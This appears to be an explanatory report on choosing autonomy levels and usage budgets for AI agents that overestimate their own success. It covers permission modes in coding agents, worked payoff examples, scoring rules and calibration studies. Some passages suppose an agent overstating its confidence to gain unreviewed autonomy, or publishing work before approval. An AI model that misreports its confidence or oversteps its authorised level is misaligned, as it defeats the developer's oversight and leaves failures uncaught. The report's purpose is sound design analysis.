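# Allocating autonomy and usage tiers to AI agents that overestimate their own reliability

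## Autonomy levels, usage tiers and the agent's own estimate of success

An AI agent is a software system that runs one or more AI models and takes actions such as editing files, running commands, searching the web and filling in forms. Whoever deploys an agent must decide in advance how much it may do before a person checks the result, and how much time, computing power and access it may use. The limits need to be loose enough that using the agent saves work, but tight enough that people can catch mistakes before they take effect.

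The right limits depend on how likely the agent is to succeed. The agent often has the best information about this because it has read the code, contract or emails involved, while the developer has at best an average success rate on earlier tasks that looked similar. But AI agents tend to overestimate their chances of success, which is a problem if they set their own limits. Economists have studied the related problem of writing contracts for overconfident people, and much of the useful theory comes from that work.

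### The user's role at each autonomy level

An autonomy level is a fixed rule for how much an agent may do before a person reviews or approves its actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. It illustrates all five with the same example, in which a user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the United States economy since 2022, and the agent can browse the web, run code and write documents.

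- Operator: the user plans and does the work. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report when the user asks, and completes lines of code.
- Collaborator: user and agent share a plan and divide it. The user might keep the hypotheses and the data analysis, hand over the reading, and take back the agent's part at any moment.
- Consultant: the agent plans and executes, and comes back for preferences and direction. The user can pause it or send comments but may have no way to edit its output directly.
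- Approver: the agent returns only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The user can say beforehand which actions need a signature.
- Observer: the agent does everything. The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch.

On this view, an agent's autonomy level is a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that runs all day in the background of an application, with a calculator as its only tool, has little agency but a lot of autonomy.

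*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes choosing the level by experiment, in an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores below a pass mark, a standby user helps a little more in each round until it passes, and the least help it needs to pass determines its level. The result measures the agent's performance over the whole set of tasks, and gives little indication of whether its current task is one of the hard ones.

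Feng and colleagues also list open questions for each level, and two of them depend on the agent's own judgement: when should an agent consult its user, and how can it reliably know when to seek approval? An agent that believes its work is going well has no reason to ask, so its estimate of its own success matters even when the developer has fixed the level and the agent has no formal say in it.

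### Approval modes and usage limits in two coding agents

Coding agents already come with something like autonomy levels. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for its coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, Claude Code can read files without asking but needs permission for most other actions. Another mode also lets it edit files and run common filesystem commands without asking. The most permissive mode removes nearly all prompts and checks, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines.

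Auto mode lies in between. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to stem from hostile text Claude has read. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in this mode. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic cautions that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

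OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two settings that govern the same choice for its agent Codex. The sandbox mode limits what Codex is able to do, and the approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. In the usual preset, Codex reads, edits and runs commands within the working folder, and asks before it edits anything outside or uses the network. Users can tighten this to read-only. They can also drop both sandbox and approvals, though OpenAI advises against it. Approval requests can be sent to a reviewer agent, which refuses critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation.

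These modes fit the five roles only loosely. Manual mode makes the user an approver, but one who approves so often that the agent has very little autonomy. More importantly, the modes separate kinds of action (reading from writing, inside the folder from outside it) and don't account for how likely the agent is to do the job well. A person or a default setting picks the mode, and asking Claude in chat to switch it has no effect.

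The other half of the decision is the usage tier, a fixed allowance of time, compute, tool calls or access that an agent may draw on. Commercial limits mostly apply to the subscriber. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* describes an allowance that may run over a five-hour window, a weekly one or both. On the Plus plan, OpenAI estimates that five hours cover 5 to 45 local messages with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model there, and 350 to 3,000 with GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI says higher reasoning effort can use up more of the allowance and does not always produce a better result. Anthropic combines five-hour and weekly limits on its paid plans and gives Max subscribers five times the usage of the Pro plan.

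Some newer controls apply to a single run of an agent, which is closer to this report's concern. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a beta feature that lets a developer tell the model how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) it has for the whole run. The model sees a running countdown and paces itself by it, but the budget is advisory. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide in Anthropic's developer cookbook, explains the enforced version, in which the developer sets a maximum cost for a session and the session pauses on reaching it. Avilla's reason is that an unattended agent has no natural point at which to stop spending, and may keep retrying an unreliable test until morning. Unlike a cap, an advisory budget leaves room for the agent's own view of how close it is to finishing.

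### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A developer can handle a certain kind of task at one of three levels. The agent's true success probability, *p*, is how often it would succeed at such tasks.

| Level | Arrangement | If the agent succeeds | If it fails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A person does the task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | The agent works, and a person reviews before anything takes effect | +4 | −6 | 10*p* − 6 |
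| C | The agent acts alone | +10 | −30 | 40*p* − 30 |

The last column weights each outcome by its probability. For level B that is 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6, and for level C it is 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30. Level A's value is zero, so level B beats it when 10*p* − 6 > 0, or *p* > 0.6. Level C beats level B when 40*p* − 30 > 10*p* − 6, or *p* > 0.8. Between 0.75 and 0.8, level C also beats level A, but level B is better than both. A developer who knew *p* would choose A below 0.6, B from 0.6 to 0.8 and C above that.

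The payoffs can be read as 10 for a finished task, −6 for a review and −30 for a failure that nobody catches. Review is then worthwhile when 30(1 − *p*) is more than 6, which means the agent fails more than one time in five. This reading assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. Feng and colleagues worry about users who lose interest and rubber-stamp whatever the agent shows them, and with such a reviewer level B would be worth less than the formula gives.

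If the agent chooses its own level, its choice depends on its self-estimate, the probability of success that it believes it has. ("Believes" is shorthand for whatever internal estimate drives the choice, and implies no view about machine minds.) Suppose an agent has *p* = 0.7 and a self-estimate of 0.85. At 0.85, level B would be worth 2.5 and level C would be worth 4, so the agent picks C in good faith. At its real success rate of 0.7, C is worth −2 and B is worth +1. The developer therefore loses an average of 3 per task compared with choosing B, and is worse off than with no agent.

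The same bias can also cost nothing. Suppose every agent overestimates itself by 0.15:

- With *p* = 0.5 and a self-estimate of 0.65, the agent picks B, which is worth −1, where A would be worth 0.
- With *p* = 0.62 it believes 0.77 and picks B, which is correct.
- With *p* = 0.66 it believes 0.81 and picks C, at −3.6, where B would be worth 0.6.
- With *p* = 0.83 it believes 0.98 and picks C, correct again.

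Overestimation does harm when a threshold lies between the agent's true probability of success and its self-estimate. The harm is greatest when the self-estimate is just above 0.8, because an unreviewed failure does so much damage. The average size of an agent's overestimate is therefore a poor guide to the harm it causes. Underestimates also do harm, though less in this example. An agent with *p* = 0.9 that believes 0.75 chooses B, worth 3, instead of C, worth 6.

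### Menus, screening and scoring rules

When a developer lets the agent choose among levels A, B and C, the levels form a menu, which is a set of autonomy levels or usage tiers that each have their own consequences for success and failure. For a human contractor the consequences are money, but for an AI agent they are less obvious and might be reward during training, or a wider or narrower choice next time. The calculation above assumed that the agent's score equals the developer's gain or loss.

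Screening means designing the menu so that agents of different ability choose different items. For example, an insurer cannot see who drives carefully, so it offers a cheap policy with a large deductible and an expensive one that covers nearly everything, and careful drivers tend to take the cheap one. Similarly, agents with accurate self-estimates would sort themselves among A, B and C at the thresholds 0.6 and 0.8, and the developer would learn something about each agent from its choice.

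A menu is incentive compatible when each agent does best, by its own beliefs, by choosing the item that the developer meant for it. The term also covers rules under which an agent reports a number and does best by reporting truthfully. In both cases, agents are sorted by their self-estimates, which may be wrong. The agent with *p* = 0.7 and a self-estimate of 0.85 follows its incentives when it picks C, which puts it in the same group as an agent that really does succeed 85% of the time.

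A developer can also ask the agent directly for a probability. The number that it states is its report, which need not equal its self-estimate. A proper scoring rule is a reward for probability reports that is highest on average when the report equals the reporter's belief. The main example is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If *r* is the report and *x* is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), the score is a penalty:

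Brier score = (*r* − *x*)²

Lower penalties are better, and they are averaged over many tasks. The rule rewards honest reporting. If an agent believes its probability of success is *q* and reports *r*, its expected penalty is *q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*², which simplifies to (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The report does not affect the second term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when *r* = *q*. An agent that believes its probability of success is 0.85 expects a penalty of 0.1275 if it reports 0.85, and 0.1375 if it reports 0.95.

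A proper scoring rule gives an agent an incentive to report what it believes, whether or not the belief is accurate. If that agent's true success probability is 0.7, its honest report of 0.85 earns an average penalty of 0.2325, against 0.21 for a report of 0.7. The difference is small and appears only after the outcomes are known. The guarantee of honest reporting also assumes that the agent has no other stake in the report. It can fail when a high report lets the agent act alone, as under a gate, a rule that grants level C to any agent whose report reaches a threshold.

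### Mistaken belief, overstatement and overstepping

An agent with *p* = 0.7 can end up doing unreviewed work in different ways, and the developer loses 30 if that work fails. The agent may believe its success rate is 0.85, report that in good faith and get level C. It may correctly estimate 0.7 but report 0.85 to get level C. Or it may have level B but publish its work before the reviewer has seen it.

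The last of these, going beyond what the developer authorised, calls for enforcement. If a user of auto mode tells Claude not to push code before a review, Anthropic's classifier blocks the push, and Claude's judgement that the condition has been met does not lift the block. But the classifier rereads such instructions from the conversation, and an instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a hard guarantee. When Codex runs on a user's own machine, it relies on a sandbox that the operating system enforces. These barriers work the same way whatever the agent believes about its chances of success. No menu can replace this security engineering, because a menu works only if an agent on level B stays on level B.

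An agent may report too high a chance of success because it believes the estimate or because it overstates what it believes. Menus, scoring rules and gates bear on both problems, but the remedies differ. Better incentives for candour can correct overstatement, but they don't help when an agent honestly reports a mistaken estimate. Someone with a record of its past results has to correct that estimate. The two problems are hard to tell apart because a developer sees the agent's reports and outcomes but never its self-estimate. If an agent reports a 0.85 chance of success on each of a hundred tasks and succeeds on seventy, either or both could be the cause. Varying the stakes can help distinguish them. If the reports drop when nothing depends on them, at least part of the excess was probably overstatement.

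## How far current agents overestimate their own success

The agent in the last example reported 0.85 confidence but succeeded 70% of the time, so it overestimated itself by 15 points. In recent experiments, many coding agents overestimated themselves by 30 points or more, and they were nearly as confident in work that failed as in work that succeeded. The second problem is harder for a developer who sets autonomy levels. The developer can correct a known 30-point overestimate by subtracting 30 points, but that won't show which of two equally confident answers is wrong.

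### Measuring the gap, calibration and discrimination

The overconfidence gap is the agent's average report minus its success rate. In the notation of the Brier score, it is the average of *r* − *x* over all tasks.

Calibration is stricter, requiring the success rate to match the reported confidence at every level. For example, about 80% of the tasks on which the agent reports 0.8 should succeed. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the standard method, which sorts the reports into bins, finds the difference between the average report and the success rate in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin.

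ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |average report in bin *k* − success rate in bin *k*|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of tasks in bin *k* and *N* is the total. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. If an agent's reports are too high in every bin, the ECE equals the gap. They differ when the agent is too confident in some bins and too cautious in others, because those errors cancel in the gap but add up in the ECE.

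Discrimination is an agent's ability to report higher confidence on tasks where it succeeds than on tasks where it fails. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen successful task has higher reported confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

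An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose that three invented agents attempt the same eight tasks and get the same results:

| Task | Outcome | Agent X reports | Agent Y reports | Agent Z reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | success | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 3 | success | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 4 | success | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
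| 5 | failure | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 6 | failure | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 7 | failure | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 8 | failure | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Gap | | 0 | +0.40 | +0.29 |
| ECE | | 0 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Brier score | | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Agent X is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a developer decide which tasks to hand over. Agent Y's reports are badly wrong, but a developer with a record of its past work would learn that 0.95 means success and 0.85 means failure, and could then sort its tasks without a mistake. This correction doesn't change Y's AUROC, because it keeps the reports in the same order. No similar correction would make X's reports useful. The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination and ranks X ahead of Y, so on its own it can mislead someone who wants to know whether an agent's reports are useful.

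Agent Z is overconfident and ranks its tasks only a little better than chance. Real coding agents mostly look like Z.

### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real code repositories in which the average solution touches about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%.

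A second agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read and search the code but not run it, so it never saw a test result. In the first condition, it saw only the task description and the untouched repository, before any attempt. In the second, it read a partial record of the work, cut off after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. In the third, it reviewed the finished patch (the set of code changes). The fourth also came after the work, but with a prompt to look for bugs before estimating. The estimates are therefore a model's judgements of another run of itself, which is a bit different from an agent grading its own work.

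| Model | Solved | Gap before | Gap after | Gap after bug hunt | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +0.35 | +0.39 | +0.26 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +0.77 | +0.55 | +0.40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +0.37 | +0.34 | +0.20 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

After seeing the finished patch, GPT estimated a 73% chance of success on average, Gemini 77% and Claude 61%. Before the work began, Gemini's average estimate was 99%, so its estimates could hardly vary with task difficulty. The errors were also mostly overestimates. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 0.3.

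The AUROC values are low and imprecise. GPT's 0.62 before the work has a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.75, and its 0.58 afterwards has an interval of 0.46 to 0.70. Claude's corresponding intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. All four are compatible with anything from near-guessing to moderate skill. A hundred tasks, of which Gemini solved only 22, are enough to establish a gap of 30 or 50 points but too few to measure small differences in ranking precisely.

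That caution applies to the paper's most surprising result. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, when they had more information, though none of the differences is significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues think that a plausible-looking patch anchors the reviewer. In one task, on the web browser qutebrowser, the agent that had seen only the description estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, an exact setting it could not look up. The agent that read the patch found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

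#### Falling confidence during the work

Estimates fell as the work went on. Claude's average was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, below the true rate of 27%. GPT's fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%.

The estimates fell about as much on tasks that went on to succeed as on tasks that failed, so the narrower gap is not good evidence that the agents got better at recognizing failure. The average estimates for the two groups stayed within 0.05 of each other, and Claude's dropped slightly more on the successes, by 46 points against 38. A developer who stopped runs whenever the estimate fell below some threshold would have stopped good runs at much the same rate as bad ones. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and last checkpoints, while GPT's stayed near 0.53 and Claude's fell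 from 0.62 to 0.52.

#### The bug-finding prompt and a fitted correction

Telling the reviewer to look for problems gave the smallest gap between predicted and actual success, among estimates made after the work, in all three models. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, while the cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a small patch for the library catalogue OpenLibrary an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer correctly noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new field, and gave the patch 25%.

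However, lower estimates are only useful if they drop more for patches that fail, and the prompt lowered GPT's estimates almost equally, by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 for patches that failed. Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method that fits a curve from reported estimates to outcomes, reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary estimates to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt.

GPT's estimates barely separated success from failure, so fitting a curve to them moves nearly all of them towards the average success rate. This can bring the error down to 0.01, but the result resembles agent X, whose reports are accurate but no use for choosing between tasks. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports the same pattern for the probability that a model assigns to each token as it writes code. Calibration cut the Brier score substantially on two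 sets of coding problems, but the corrected numbers predicted success hardly better than using the benchmark's average pass rate for every problem.

The bug hunt may have added information for Gemini and Claude. It lowered Gemini's estimates by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on good ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Neither difference is statistically significant at this sample size, but Claude's is close enough that I expect a larger experiment would be worth running.

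Combining estimates had mixed results. Taking the higher of the estimates made before and after the work gave GPT its best ranking, an AUROC of 0.68, but also its largest gap, 44 points. Asking several models didn't help much. Before the work, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Their errors overlap, so their agreement is weak evidence that a prediction is correct.

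Agents' favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the overestimates. In a small comparison on 25 tasks, both models rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19, and every combination of rater and patch author was overconfident.

### Asking the working agent after every step

In the first experiment of *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested models on 1,140 short Python problems from the benchmark BigCodeBench. Each model estimated the probability that it would solve a given problem in one attempt, and separately tried to solve it. The prompt warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very costly mistake.

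Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking problems by how likely they were to solve them. In the Llama and GPT families, newer and more capable models were no better at predicting their success. In the Claude family, they overestimated less and ranked problems better, as measured by AUROC. But the earliest Claude models ranked problems poorly, and most Claude models still did so worse than several Llama and GPT models. Barkan and colleagues had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the whole problem before giving its estimate. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a model predicts its success when it can reason first.

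Their third experiment removed that restriction. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark of fixes to real repositories. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls and had to estimate its chance of success after every one. The prompt told the models that the accuracy of their estimates was what counted.

The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, so their AUROC rose at first. But their confidence also rose, more slowly, on tasks they would fail, and in the later steps their AUROC fell below its starting value. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less overconfident. Most of the OpenAI models did get better at ranking tasks as they worked. The models with reasoning switched on were no less overconfident than the others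 and no better at ranking tasks.

This is hard to reconcile with the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues observed. The models and tasks differ, and so does the source of the estimate. In the SWE-bench Verified experiment, the agent doing the task gave the estimate partway through, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 was reading a record of another run. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which also found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rates, suggests that an agent that has committed to an action is inclined to justify it. This explanation would fit both results, since a separate reader has made no such commitment, but no experiment has varied who gives the estimate while keeping the model and tasks the same.

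In an experiment where models accepted or declined paid contracts, their choices mostly agreed with their stated probabilities. This is some reason to treat those probabilities as self-estimates that the models act on.

### Research tasks, exam questions and data analysis

Agents' estimates of their own success are much more informative on some tasks other than coding. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested five open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on questions that require long web searches or expert knowledge. The agents reported their confidence at every step, and their final reports had an average AUROC of 0.85, far better than any result in the SWE-bench Pro experiment.

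Halfway through a run, none of the signals that Li and colleagues tried had an average AUROC above 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. This seems to be because a research agent keeps changing where it looks. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, 87% of runs had at least one detectable change of direction, and the average was 8.5. Confidence in a line of search the agent is about to abandon can't predict much. Once the agent settled on a direction, its confidence rose by 15 points on answers that proved correct and fell by 6 on answers that proved wrong, compared with its average over the first 70% of the run.

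The agents were overconfident despite the good ranking. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77% and their success rate 31%. By the end, their average confidence fell to 65%, with an ECE of 0.34. These agents look more like agent Y than agent Z.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents' confidence estimates are better on questions than on code. A small 2026 test of two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, covered 2,004 decisions on four benchmarks and asked whether low confidence could pick out the decisions that need human review. Confidence was useful on structured question answering but of little use on SWE-bench Verified. But Li and colleagues also ran three of their models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, where the final AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.87. Midway it was between 0.66 and 0.78, better than on the research questions. Agents on Terminal-Bench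 see what their commands do, while the reviewers on SWE-bench Pro could only read. Evidence from running the code may matter more than the kind of task, though nobody has tested that directly.

Ranking ability also varies within a single model, which an average over a whole exam would hide. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured it for 33 models by subject area on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an AUROC of 0.76 on applied subjects but 0.50 on social ones, where its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

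Agents seem to judge reliability relatively poorly in data analysis. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read a finished analysis and guessed how often a rerun with slightly different but reasonable choices would give a more positive answer. Its guesses correlated only moderately with the rerun results (0.34, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking). When the data contained no real effect, which is when an analyst most needs a warning, the correlation fell to 0.18.

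### Models released since these experiments

The evidence on the several generations of models released since then is patchier, but some still show the large gap. In *AgentTime* (2026), Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5, running in Codex, predicted their own scores on the hidden tests of ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. Both overestimated their scores by 20 points on average, often predicting scores near 80% regardless of the result, and their predictions had little correlation with their performance on each task.

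Unlike the older models, Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. It estimated 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. This could be real progress, but Opus 5 gave its estimates in a separate turn after the work, while the older models gave theirs in the same turn as the work, so the method of asking may account for some of the change. The estimates are also of test scores, and a 10-point error doesn't show whether an agent is right about whether the program works.

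On question answering, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol reported a confidence of about 98 out of 100 but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated under the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

The evidence for the most recent models is only indirect. *NIBench* (2026) had agents judge scientific claims from brain-imaging data. Claude Opus 5.5 was too certain in 18 judgements and too cautious in 11, whereas GPT-6 Astra was too certain in 7 and too cautious in 22. These errors are about scientific claims, so they don't show how either model rates its own chance of finishing a task, but they are a reason not to assume that every new model errs on the side of confidence.

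Nobody appears to have repeated the main coding results on these newer models. These results include the comparison of estimates made before, during and after the work, the uninformative fall in confidence during the work, the advantage of a fitted correction over a bug-finding prompt, and the Sonnet models' growing overconfidence with each tool call. A developer who uses a 2026 model should treat the older gaps between estimated and actual success as a reason to measure that model's gap, not as an estimate of it.

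### How stated confidence affects a reviewer

At level B in the worked example, a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect. Seeing the agent's confidence can change how well that person reviews. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answers.

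The advice was right on half of the puzzles. On eight puzzles the confidence matched the advice, meaning it was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. On seven it was reversed, and on the other five it was medium. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when confidence matched and by 2 points when it didn't. Mismatched confidence led people to follow wrong advice more often when confidence was high and to turn down correct advice when it was low.

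Reviewing code is not the same as solving puzzles, and everyone in the experiment got the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles themselves may explain some of the difference. The mismatch was also harsher than what overconfident agents produce. An agent that is confident about everything rarely leads people to reject correct work. It typically errs by being confident in wrong work, and the participants' accuracy dropped sharply in those cases.

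In the worked example, even a small loss of vigilance by the reviewer can remove all the value of Level B. If the reviewer misses a share *m* of the failures, and each miss subtracts the usual 30, Level B is worth 10*p* − 6 − 30*m*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.7 it is worth 1 with a perfect reviewer and nothing with one who misses one failure in nine. Until someone has checked an agent's confidence against its results, it is probably safer not to show the reviewer its raw confidence number.

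### Choosing a level with estimates like these

After the work, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated its chance of success at 73% on average. In the worked example, an agent that believed this estimate would choose level B. At its true success rate of 35%, level B is worth −2.5 per task, and the developer would do better to give the work to a person. Subtracting the gap between the two rates corrects the mistake, but the result is just the success rate, which the developer already knew.

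The reports are useful only if they can identify individual tasks that should get a different level. How useful they are depends on the AUROC and on how close the success rate is to a threshold. This can be estimated roughly by assuming that an ideal correction has removed all the miscalibration and that the underlying signal follows a bell curve of the same width for successes and failures.

- With a success rate of 35% and an AUROC of 0.6, about 2 tasks in 1,000 would have a corrected probability above 0.6, the threshold for level B. The developer might as well ignore the reports.
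- With the same success rate and an AUROC of 0.85, about 23 tasks in 100 would clear 0.6, and 10 of those would clear 0.8, the threshold for level C.
- With a success rate of 70% and an AUROC of 0.6, the reports would move about 8 tasks in 100 up to level C and 10 down to level A. That adds about 0.1 per task to the 1 that the developer would earn by using level B throughout.

Weak estimates are nearly useless on work that is far too hard for the agent, and slightly useful on work where the choice of level was already close.

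The correction also has to be measured at the same point in the task as the estimate it adjusts. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 37 points too high before the work, 10 points too low three quarters of the way through, and 34 points too high at the end, so applying the end-of-task correction to an estimate from the middle would make it less accurate. The correction also has to match the model and prompt. Gemini's gap was more than twice Claude's before the work, and the bug-hunting prompt reduced every model's gap by 13 to 15 points.

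Asking agents for their confidence at the end of a run helps most on research tasks, where Li and colleagues found that confidence ranked runs best, but a gate based on uncorrected confidence would still let too many failed runs through. In their data, 54% of failed runs ended with a confidence of 0.8 or more, and 24% with 0.9 or more. At their average failure rate of 62%, roughly half of the runs that passed a gate at 0.8 would have been correct, and about two thirds of those that passed at 0.9. In the worked example, runs that passed the 0.9 gate would be worth about −2.8 each at level C and +0.8 at level B. On this evidence, a run still warrants review when the agent says it is 90% sure.

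## Designing the menu when the size of the overestimate is known

Suppose a developer knows that an agent always overestimates its chance of success by the same amount, say 15 percentage points. The developer can still let the agent choose its own level, but change the rewards so that the agent's mistaken belief leads it to the right choice. This works only if the agent acts on what it believes and responds to the rewards.

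### Whether agents act on their estimates

The best evidence that agents act on their estimates is the second experiment by Barkan and colleagues. Each model played a software contractor and received nine offers in a row, each for a short Python task that paid $1 if the code passed every test and cost $1 if it didn't. The model stated its probability of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. It could see all its earlier decisions and results throughout. Its instructions were to maximise profit, to decline contracts it wasn't confident about, and to treat past failures on accepted contracts as a sign of overconfidence.

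The tasks came from two pools, 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. For two models released later, the experimenters swapped some tasks to keep this true. Each model went through all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, so half the tasks were solvable. A model that accepted everything or declined everything would earn nothing on average, and one that accepted exactly the solvable tasks would earn 50 cents per contract.

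GPT-4.1 was about as confident on the ninth contract as on the first, accepted it about as often, and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It got no better at telling which tasks it could do, and its average estimate fell only a little, so the increase in profit came from being more cautious. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, while Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models still expected to succeed more than half the time.

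Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the decisions followed from the estimates. They grouped each model's contracts by how much money it had at the time, and for each group found the cutoff in estimated chance of success that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These cutoffs predicted nearly all of every model's decisions. They also showed that every model was averse to risk. With $1 at stake either way, a model that cared only about average profit would accept whenever its estimate was above 0.5. A model that accepts only above 0.7 treats losing a dollar as 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 times, as bad as gaining a dollar is good.

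An agent's caution can cancel out its overconfidence. If it overestimates its chance of success by 20 points but requires an estimate of 0.7 when 0.5 would be enough, it makes the right choices. Sonnet 3.5 seems to have moved towards something like this.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence for menus. Each model gave its estimate and its decision in the same reply, so it may have picked a number to suit the decision. The stakes also never changed, so the experiment did not test whether an agent's cutoff moves with the rewards, which a developer needs in order to correct a menu by changing them.

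Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer or skip exam questions. A correct answer scored 1, a skipped question scored 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, a penalty stated in the prompt that ranged from 0.1 to 100. An agent that maximises its expected score should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for 10 and 0.99 for 100. But the models answered almost everything at every penalty, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

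When Wang and colleagues applied the formula to the models' stated confidence and overrode their choices, all ten models did better on that exam. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for skipping every question, because their stated confidence was much too high.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) may help reconcile the two results. Qwen 80B, an open-weight model, skipped questions according to its confidence without being told what threshold to use. It was equally likely to answer or skip at about 67.5% confidence, and the switch was spread over roughly 11 points on either side. Models may have a habitual confidence threshold for acting that shifts more after visible failures than after a change to a number in the prompt.

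It is therefore safer for the developer to ask for the agent's probability, work out which item an agent with that belief should choose, and assign it. This gives the same result as a working menu, as long as the agent keeps reporting what it believes.

### A corrected menu for a 15-point overestimate

The worked example used the developer's own gains and losses as the agent's score, but the two can be different. The developer's value depends on *p* (10*p* − 6 for level B and 40*p* − 30 for level C), but the agent weighs its rewards by its self-estimate, *q*. The incentive constraints, which are the conditions under which the agent prefers the item meant for it, must therefore use *q*. The developer's value must still be calculated with *p*, because using *q* would make the developer overestimate the agent's reliability too.

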